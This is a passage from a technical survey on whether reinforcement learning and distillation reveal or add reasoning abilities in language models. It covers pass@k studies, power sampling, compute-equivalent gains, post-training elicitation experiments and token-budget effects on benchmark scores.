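Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, allowing up to k = 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

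They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several stages.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

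Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on new problems but lowered its coverage, the share of those problems it could solve in 256 attempts. The last 300 training steps added 16 points of accuracy on the training problems and only 3 on the new ones. It is less certain that training lowers coverage than that it fails to raise it, because the drop depends on the algorithm and the length of training. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and three of them produced models with coverage at most a point above the base model's 69.1%.

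The solved problems also overlapped heavily. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes outputs more varied, until they were as varied as the base model's. This improved the trained model's results slightly but did not close the gap at large k.

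Fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces, by contrast, apparently taught a model to solve problems that its base model could not. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tried.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, reached a similar conclusion by looking inside the models. They automatically sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that, when added to the base model's internal state, makes it more likely to take that kind of step. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes all the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the hybrid identifies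 the kind of step the reasoning model is taking and applies the matching vector.

For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gain on mathematics tests. With the largest, a 32-billion-parameter model, it raised the base model's GSM8K score from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the trained model. Random vectors in place of the real ones made the base model worse. For models trained on a teacher's traces, the recovery was about 11%. (That average seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.)

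The hybrid's success suggests that the base model could already carry out the steps, and that reinforcement learning taught it when to use them. But the hybrid still has to run the trained model alongside the base model to decide when to use each step, and knowing when to check a result is a large part of being good at mathematics. Venhoff and colleagues also accept that the low figure for distilled models may reflect weak steering vectors rather than new abilities in those models.

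### Getting the gain without training

If reinforcement learning only makes good chains more likely, a tester might get the same effect by changing how they sample from the base model. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the probability of every complete response to a power α and rescales the results. With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

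The method approximates this distribution because listing every possible response is infeasible. As the response grows, the method repeatedly picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and chooses between the old and new versions using a rule that favours the more probable text. It needs no training, answer key or second model, but in these experiments it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

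| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Trained with GRPO on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Power sampling recovered most of the gain from GRPO on mathematics and did better than GRPO on programming, which the training had not covered. Lowering the temperature alone, which makes the most probable next token more likely to be picked at each point, produced two thirds of the mathematics gain. A tester who sampled the base model at full randomness would have mistaken much of the effect of that randomness for missing ability.

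The exact theory behind power sampling matters less than it first seemed. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that the practical samplers do not get close to the intended distribution. A much simpler method, which generates several responses in parallel and regularly keeps those with the highest probability under the model, reproduced most of the samplers' gains. Training a model to match the intended distribution more closely produced noisy gains, and only with some models and tasks. The simpler method's results still support the view that reasoning training reveals an ability, because the method selects responses using only the base model's own probabilities.

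### Luck and ability at large k

Success in one of 256 attempts could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would be right at least once in 256 attempts with probability 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%, and in 1,024 attempts with probability 64%. The chance could be higher for a real model if its guesses cluster around plausible values.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought that led to correct answers on problems a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems on GSM8K, and 24 of them had at least one sound chain. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model occasionally got right when answering directly, without a chain of thought, since it could be guessing those. The base model had solved seven of the hardest remaining problems, and five of the six they could judge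 had a sound chain. The trained model did about as well, with four out of six.

Even careful readers can disagree about whether a chain of reasoning is sound. In one chain that Yue and colleagues print as an example of a correct solution, the model has to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. It sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then computes 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. Its method was clearly right, but it reached the correct answer, 73, by luck, because the two errors cancel.

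Programming gives stronger evidence because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident. The starting models caught up there too, so most success at large k on these tests seems to come from real but weak ability. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts is useful to someone who can check every attempt automatically. Without such a check, the user would have to pick one of the 200 answers, and a majority vote would usually pick a wrong one.

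Failure at large k is also inconclusive. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model that fails all 256 independent attempts could still have a success rate of up to 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. If the model succeeds after training, the training may have raised a success rate of 1% that the first test missed.

### The evidence that training adds

The pass@k results come from particular training runs, mostly short ones on small models, so they do not show that reinforcement learning can never add an ability. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025) as finding that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve.

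Their own study tries to address groups in which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they ran up to 256 attempts per training problem to find those the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20–43 of these, then applied GRPO to a wider set of problems. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had left 538 test problems unsolved in 256 attempts, counting each model separately, and the trained models solved 226 of them. The trained models left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they also failed on about 38 that the starting models had solved.

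This is evidence that the whole procedure adds something, but the new ability may have come from the teacher. Cai and colleagues compare their method with the starting model and with ordinary RLVR, but not with a model given only the teacher's solutions, so we can't tell from their comparisons how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

Some of the scores also look too low. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and 16.7% within 256 attempts. An earlier distilled DeepSeek model had scored 72.6% at pass@1, though it was four times the size. A low token limit or a fault in reading the answers could produce such low scores. If so, training that made responses shorter or tidier would look like new mathematical ability. The paper also gives two different pass@1 scores for the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. One table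 gives 63.9%, while another gives 46.1% for one attempt and 63.9% for two.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Earlier studies used different models, tests and token budgets, so their explanations of the gain were hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues tested several of these explanations on one pair of models, using all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. RLVR had raised pass@1 on these problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers changed how the base model generated text and measured how much of the 9.3-point gain each change recovered.

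The most successful change was a procedure called RL-Replace, which computes each model's most probable next token from the same text. If the tokens differ, it uses the trained model's choice. Otherwise it samples from the base model as usual.

| Method | Pass@1 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% | none |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
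| The same opening, with the base model's top token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| RL-Replace | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

RL-Replace took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model. On MATH500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

The trained model nearly always begins its responses with "Alright, I have this problem". Making the base model start with "Alright" raised its score by 3.2 points, about a third of the gain from training. Any tester who can set the start of a response could do this without training the model. Starting with "Alright, I" gave a smaller gain of 1.6 points, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

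Full power sampling did no better on AIME than always choosing the most probable token. It also nearly doubled the share of responses that ended in repetition and the share with no final answer, which rose from 12% to 22%. On MATH500 it added 2.4 points for the same base model, compared with the 25 points that Karan and Du report for theirs. Much of the difference comes from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with a base model already sampled at a low temperature, and Karan and Du's gain over that kind of baseline was only about 6 points.

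The later borrowed tokens, most of them ordinary changes of wording, contributed more than the opening. In a sample of successful responses, opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up under 3% of the replacements. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule more than halved its accuracy, to 4.5%, and adding an "Alright" opening cut it to 0.3%. The trained model writes "Wait" often, but when a check is worth making.

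The 4% figure may understate the trained model's influence. In most text, the next token is fairly predictable and related models will agree on it, so even a small share of replaced tokens can matter. RL-Replace responses averaged 6,217 tokens, which means the trained model supplied about 250 tokens in each one. Each of these also changed what the base model wrote next, and responses became nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The base model could evidently carry out the reasoning once steered, but the steering came from training.

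The results for repeated attempts support the case for revealing more directly.

| Qwen3-4B, 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| RL-Replace | 19.0% | 29.7% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

Four attempts by the base model solved about as many problems as one attempt by the trained model, and by 256 attempts the two were level. RL-Replace did better than either, with a statistically significant lead over the trained model and a not quite significant lead over the base model. Choosing at random between the two models for each whole response gave only 61.5%, so the advantage came from combining them within a response. The trained model's pass@256 therefore understates how useful its choices were, because training had also made its responses less varied. Zhang and colleagues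 say this does not prove that the trained model found reasoning the base model lacked.

These studies suggest that RLVR on small models mostly makes existing abilities reliable, while fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces (distillation) often adds new ones. A score after RLVR is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the original model could do with several attempts and a way to check them. A tester should compare a score after distillation with the original model's pass@k before attributing it to the original. These conclusions may not hold for frontier models, whose reinforcement learning is on a far larger scale than in any of these experiments.

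### Controls that separate revealing from teaching

A tester can also limit what the training could teach. If a model improves after training that contained almost no useful information, it probably had the ability already. This test is clearest when researchers plant an ability in a model and hide it, because they then know the ability is there. For abilities that weren't planted, they have to restrict the training data or the reward.

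Training only on the model's own traces, as Zelikman and colleagues did, rules out copying from a teacher. The answer key still provides information, because it determines which attempts the model learns to imitate. Talwar and colleagues describe work that removed the key as well and used the model's confidence in its own answers as the only reward. This matched ordinary RLVR on the kind of problem used in training.

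Training on very few examples limits how many new facts a model can learn. Talwar and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning on a single problem recovered most of the gain usually credited to training on thousands. One problem cannot teach much mathematics, so this is good evidence that the training revealed an existing ability. *s1* and *LIMO* provide weaker evidence because they used about 1,000 long traces, which can contain millions of tokens of a stronger model's reasoning.

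If training on unrelated problems improves a model's score in a subject, the training can't have done so by teaching knowledge of that subject. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning traces from the number game Countdown. Its AIME score rose about half as much as it did with traces from real mathematics problems, and its scores also rose from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming. Countdown could still have taught the model the habit of trying an approach, checking it and going back, and Ren and colleagues describe such habits as what carries over to other subjects. A tester would have to decide whether that habit counts as a new ability.

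As a control, Shao, Li and colleagues trained models in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) with random or wrong rewards, whose relation to correct answers was weak, absent or negative. According to Talwar and colleagues, mathematical reasoning still improved. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so an improvement has to come from something the model already had.

Reasoning training might reveal only a memory of the test, caused by contamination of the pretraining data. Any training that makes the model favour its most probable text could then bring back the remembered answers. This would raise the score without improving reasoning, and the gain would not carry over to new problems. The objection applies to much of the evidence that training reveals an existing ability, because the studies rely heavily on Qwen models and on MATH500, whose problems have been public since 2021.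 A base model that solves an old problem once in 256 attempts may be recalling part of a published solution, even if its chain of thought is sound.

Several results are hard to explain by memorization alone. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves on programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, most of which were probably too recent to be in the models' pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues removed AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from their training set. Their base model did no better on those exams (8.9%) than on the 2024 and 2025 ones (11.2%), although the older solutions had been online for longer. RL-Replace also recovered 86% of the gain on the 2025 exam.

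A tester can check for contamination by giving the base model the first half of a test problem and seeing whether it writes the second half word for word. Running the whole comparison on problems written after the model's pretraining data was collected is even safer. If a gain from random rewards disappears on these new problems, it probably came from recall, while a gain that persists is much better evidence that the model could already reason.

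## Measuring the gain in units of training compute

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing gains across tests. Ten points on competition problems may reflect more progress than ten points on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and tests of how well a model predicts text don't use points. Researchers therefore convert gains into a common unit, usually training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Models trained with more compute generally score higher, so researchers can express a method's gain as the extra compute that would have produced the same improvement.

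### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. They define it in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the method.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to score p*.
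4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, meaning they split the compute between model size and amount of training text in the way that gives the best score. The extra compute in step 3 goes into additional ordinary pretraining, not into training aimed at the test.

Step 3 is the hard one, because usually nobody has trained the larger model. The tester has to estimate how the score rises with compute. Suppose that it rises 5 points each time compute doubles. A method that adds 15 points then does the work of three doublings, so its compute-equivalent gain is 2³ = 8. In general, if the relation is this simple,

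compute-equivalent gain = 2^(points added / points per doubling).

The same 15 points would equal a factor of 2 in training compute on a test where each doubling adds 15 points, and a factor of about 1,000 where each doubling adds 1.5. A very large factor can therefore mean that the method is powerful or that extra pretraining hardly helps on that test. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the points per doubling, because that number is in the exponent. If each doubling in the first example added 4 or 6 points instead of 5, the gain would be a factor of 13 or 6 instead of 8.

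### The estimates from 2023

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. For chain-of-thought prompting, they used Wei and colleagues' results with PaLM. PaLM's three sizes were all trained on the same amount of text, so training compute grew in proportion to model size. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% with a chain of thought, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% when answering directly. The larger model had taken about 9 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 9-fold increase in training compute. On a task of joining letters from several words, even the 8-billion-parameter model with a chain of thought beat the largest model without one, so the gain was more than 67-fold.

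Davidson and colleagues summarize the gain from chain of thought as above 9 on many benchmarks, with about ten times as much inference compute (the compute used to produce an answer). They estimated the increase in inference compute from the prompts, in which answers with worked reasoning were up to ten times as long as those without.

This figure is a lower bound because the comparison shows that a model with 9 times the compute was not enough, but not how much compute would have been. Many of their other figures are lower bounds for the same reason. A straight line through the direct scores of the two larger PaLM models would put the GSM8K gain near 200 times the compute. That is probably too high, since the direct scores were rising faster as the models grew.

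The lower bound may be too high. Google trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so a model that used the same compute with a better balance of size and text would have scored higher and narrowed the gap. Davidson and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from Lanham and colleagues' results, using models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters that were probably better balanced. On seven of the eight tests, the gain from a chain of thought was equivalent to only 1.2 to 2 times the training compute. Most of these tests involve little mathematics, which also lowers the figure.

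The calculation failed on the eighth test, the AQuA algebra problems. Without a chain of thought, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and produced a meaningless gain of 0.05.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that learning from a teacher model improves performance about as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute. They base this on Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fine-tuning used about 2.5% as much compute as Orca's original training, and Orca then roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues took the middle of a plausible range, from 4 to 24 times Orca's. The two models also differed in architecture and training data.

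This figure leaves out the compute used to train the teachers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) notes that this is partly why distillation looks very efficient, and that distillation doesn't produce capabilities beyond those of existing larger models. A gain of 10 from a teacher therefore describes how much training compute a small model can save in catching up, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the strongest model available.

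According to Epoch AI's summary, the methods in the survey typically improve performance on relevant benchmarks as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The one-time compute they require is less than 10% of that used for pretraining, and often less than 0.1%. The gains from different methods probably don't multiply. A model fine-tuned on a teacher's reasoning already writes out its steps, so adding a chain-of-thought prompt would not bring another ninefold gain.

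### Reasoning training

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied the measure to reasoning models in August 2025. They plotted the scores of a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, against pretraining compute and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that suits scores bounded by 0% and 100%. They then paired a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was probably built on. The gain is the compute at which the fitted curve f reaches the reasoning model's score p*, divided by the ordinary model's compute C, or f⁻¹(p*) / C.

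The gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9 for o1-high, OpenAI's first full reasoning model at its high-effort setting, compared with GPT-4o. Other pairs of models and two tests of competition mathematics gave figures between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Ho and Berg think this is plausibly a bigger improvement than the transformer architecture was, at least on these tests.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the compute for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning at about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Counting this extra compute would lower a tenfold gain to about eightfold.

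The pairs are partly guesses, because the companies have not said which model each reasoning model started from. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. For Anthropic's models, Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. If the newer model had other improvements too, the estimate wrongly includes their effect in the gain from reasoning. The curve introduces an error in the opposite direction, because later models in a family usually have better data and algorithms as well as more compute. This makes compute look more effective than it is, so the reasoning model's lead converts into too small a multiple of training compute. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel, and the evidence supports little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

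The gain also varies with the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on benchmarks where it had scores for both. The reasoning models did essentially no better on average on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and improved by more than 5 points on most of the others. Tests with little sign of improvement include working out where a photograph was taken and writing creative fiction. Real work may include a larger share of tasks with no gain, because benchmark questions tend to have answers that a program can check, and reasoning training works best on such questions.

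### How much comes from thinking longer

These gains combine the effects of extra training and longer thinking. Users can partly separate the two effects in Claude 3.7 Sonnet by turning off its extended thinking, which doesn't change the weights. Ho and Berg credited training with the improvement from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off, and longer thinking with the rest. The two contributions were roughly equal. Because compute factors multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

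But 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off, so the half attributed to training is partly due to extra thinking. Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) corrects for this using the same data. Ord fitted a line to 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy at different response lengths and used it to estimate the model's score at 3.5 Sonnet's length. The difference between that estimate and 3.5 Sonnet's own score is the gain from training with response length held equal.

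| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer responses | Share from longer responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's result contradicts Ho and Berg's less than it appears to, because Ord divides up percentage points, while Ho and Berg divide up compute factors. Correcting for length still seems right, and it attributes much of the gain to thinking time instead of training. Neither method can assign the part of the gain that needs both training and thinking time. As Ord acknowledges, training taught the model to make good use of responses up to 30 times as long, and there is no reason to think 3.5 Sonnet would have gained 28 points by writing more.

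Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to Ord's broader claim that recent AI progress depends mainly on using more compute per task. Newer models take on larger tasks, which need more tokens, just as they would take a person more hours. The objection matters for trends over time but doesn't affect the table, because both models in it answered the same questions.

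Performance also improves slowly with reinforcement learning compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's reasoning models that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 refers to pretraining compute, so it does not indicate what ten times more reasoning training would do.

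### One method, many factors

Newer estimates like this are lacking. In February 2026, Epoch AI still gave a figure of about 10 for early reasoning models, and explained that developers publish too little about their post-training compute to establish a trend. Its research page, *AI software progress*, listed no newer figure in late November.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides later evidence, though not in units of training compute. It fitted trends to four measures of capability. On three of them, which mostly cover mathematics and programming, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. If the gap between reasoning models and other models is growing, a factor estimated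 from o1 is probably too low for current models in mathematics and programming. But longer thinking, more reinforcement learning and the switch to reasoning models all came within a few months of each other, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects.

A single factor can mislead even at one point in time, because a method's value depends on the size of the model. In the PaLM results, a chain of thought lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, so its compute-equivalent gain was below 1, while at 62 billion parameters the gain was above 9. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) addresses this by expressing the gain as a function of compute, f(C), and giving a number only for a stated scale. In its comparison of transformers with an older design, the transformers' advantage grew from 6.3x to 26x as training compute rose thirtyfold.

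Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the same dependence for reinforcement learning. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then on reasoning traces made of possible continuations, and finally by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models pretrained for longer scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. A 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

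The choice of score mattered as much. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the chess models' accuracy on a single attempt. But for the larger models it hardly changed the share of puzzles they solved within 16 attempts (pass@16), and spending the compute on more pretraining often raised that share more. Measured by pass@16, the compute-equivalent gain of reinforcement learning would be close to 1 for those models.

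The benefit of a better base model may not last indefinitely. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included some difficult material but not much, adding more than 22 points at pass@128 on the hardest problems. Once pretraining covered such material well, the gain was modest. Shen's models may not have reached that stage.

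Davidson and colleagues had called for controlled experiments to replace comparisons between published models. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment for fine-tuning on reasoning traces. A single teacher answered the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, and students of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, learned from one set of answers or the other. The reasoning traces were 5 to 20 times as long as the plain answers, so the compute they used could have gone into a larger student trained on plain answers. At equal compute, plain answers were the best choice or close to it in most cases across 18 benchmarks. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks and only for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

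This result is a warning to developers deciding how to allocate compute, but it matters less for capability estimates. A tester must assess a particular model and can't swap it for a larger one, so the higher score counts even if getting it took a lot of compute.

### What remains after competent post-training

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured the effect of post-training directly in 2024. OpenAI gave it access to the base model of GPT-4, so METR could compare versions of the same model rather than guess which models to pair. The test had 195 tasks for AI agents, including repairing a faulty server, building a simple website, and answering hard science questions using the web. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens.

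| GPT-4 agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model, simple scaffold | 5 ± 2% |
| After OpenAI's post-training (June 2023 version), simple scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| The same model after METR's improvements | 38 ± 6% |

METR's improvements included better prompts, more tools, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The extra 8 points were not statistically significant. If the two margins of error are independent, the difference is about 8 ± 8.5 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points.

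METR found that the gain from OpenAI's post-training was comparable to that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, which would make the compute-equivalent gain of the post-training roughly 10 on these tasks. On the same scale, METR's own 8-point gain would correspond to a factor of about 2. Both conversions are very rough because the compute figures are estimates from outside OpenAI.

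The experiment suggests that the first competent round of post-training brings most of the gain, and that later prompting and scaffolding add much less. METR cautions that both gains may be mismeasured. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% may be too low and the first gain overestimated. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried, so the second gain may be underestimated.

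Later results on scaffolds are mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. It compared them by time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in 14.5%, so neither agent was clearly better than METR's scaffold. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

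Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best of three scaffolds than with the worst when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and 14 points higher when those runs were counted as failures. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. The simplest scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. The two more elaborate scaffolds made the model write a plan, so they may have supplied some of the written reasoning that the mode normally provides.

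None of these experiments tested a new kind of training. GPT-4o's post-training was already competent by 2024 standards, yet reasoning training still produced an improvement that Epoch AI estimated was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute. Small gains from better prompts and scaffolds are therefore weak evidence that a model is near its limit, which is one reason some evaluators add a safety margin to their results.

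## Making the comparison fair: budgets, noise and reporting

The gain from written reasoning is the difference between the scores with and without it, so any other difference between the two runs can inflate or hide the gain. The prompt, the token budget, the temperature, the number of attempts and the program that extracts the answers can each move a score by several points, as much as many reported gains.

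Holding all of these fixed is not always right. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends scoring every response by the same rules. But a prompt that suits one model may handicap another, so testers who want to know what each model can do may need different generation settings for each. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* similarly reports that, in AISI's work, some models responded well to worked examples, while others were sensitive to temperature. The same reasoning applies when comparing two conditions on one model. If a tester tries ten chain-of-thought prompts and only one direct-answer prompt, part of the gain from chain-of-thought comes from trying more prompts.

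### When the limit cuts the reasoning off

A model that reaches its token budget before it finishes gives no answer, and the grading program normally counts that as wrong. Direct answers are so short that they almost never reach the budget. A low budget therefore lowers only the reasoning score, and the tester may record a failure when the model just needed more tokens.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, trained small models to reason in fewer tokens and compared them with much larger ones on AIME 2025. Kimi-1T-32B, an open model with a trillion parameters, scored 0%, and its responses averaged exactly 2,048 tokens. That is a round number in computing, so every response almost certainly hit a limit of 2,048. The small models had a limit of 8,192, and one with 8 billion parameters scored 33.3% with an average of 3,276 tokens. The lower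 limit probably also cut off nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, which averaged 2,020 tokens and scored 10%, yet Zeng and colleagues conclude that their method can beat Gemini at matched reasoning length. The comparison is no evidence that the large models can't solve the problems, though it is good evidence that the small ones are concise.

Plotting accuracy against token budget shows whether a limit is too low. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four open models seven limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens and counted unfinished responses as wrong. The table gives some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Meta's Llama-3.3 70B.

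| Token limit | GPT-OSS, GSM8K | GPT-OSS, MATH500 | Llama-3.3, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.6% | at most 13.5% | 21.3% |
| 512 | 79.2% | 30.0% | 49.4% |
| 1,024 | 92.3% | 48.2% | 63.3% |
| 4,096 | 94.9% | 70.8% | 67.1% |

GSM8K accuracy rises steeply as the token limit increases to 1,024, then almost levels off, gaining only 2.6 points over the last two doublings of the limit. More tokens would probably add little to the final 94.9%. GPT-OSS's accuracy on MATH500 is still rising by about 11 points per doubling at the highest limit tested, so its 70.8% is clearly a lower bound. The token limit also changes which model scores higher on MATH500. Llama led GPT-OSS by 15 points at 1,024 tokens, but GPT-OSS led by 3.7 points at 4,096, a difference small enough to be chance.

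A high share of unfinished responses is a quick sign that the token limit may be lowering a model's score. Qwen-3 32B, a reasoning model, ran out of tokens on 59.7% of GPQA Diamond questions even at the highest limit, so it could not have scored above 40.3%. Leaving out unfinished responses makes the score too high, because models tend to finish the easier questions. Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore also compared the models on only the questions that all four had finished. On MATH500, GPT-OSS led on the full set, but Qwen led on this subset.

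### Choosing a limit

Budget forcing ends only the reasoning at the limit, and the model then answers. *LLM Complexity* (2026) describes using this to draw a curve from one response. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, the software cuts the trace at a series of points from 1,000 tokens upwards, and the model answers at each cut. Because every point comes from the same reasoning, chance differences between chains can't distort the curve.

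Low token limits reduce accuracy much less when the model still gets to answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 was roughly flat from 256 reasoning tokens upwards, although accuracy on AIME never levelled off. GPT-OSS, by contrast, scored 46 points lower on GSM8K with a hard limit of 256 tokens than with one of 4,096. The models and set-ups differ, but the kind of limit probably explains much of the difference, since a model that has to answer can guess from half-finished working or complete the working in its visible reply.

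A model sometimes scores higher when its reasoning is limited more tightly. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) describes a model that reads images and text and that, on some tasks, scored lower with unrestricted reasoning than with no reasoning. Stopping the reasoning earlier raised the score, possibly because it ended repetitive loops.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends setting the token limit by measuring how long responses run. In one of its experiments, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answers wrong. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected none of 1,319 answers and made one correct answer wrong, while the average response grew by only 2.9 tokens.

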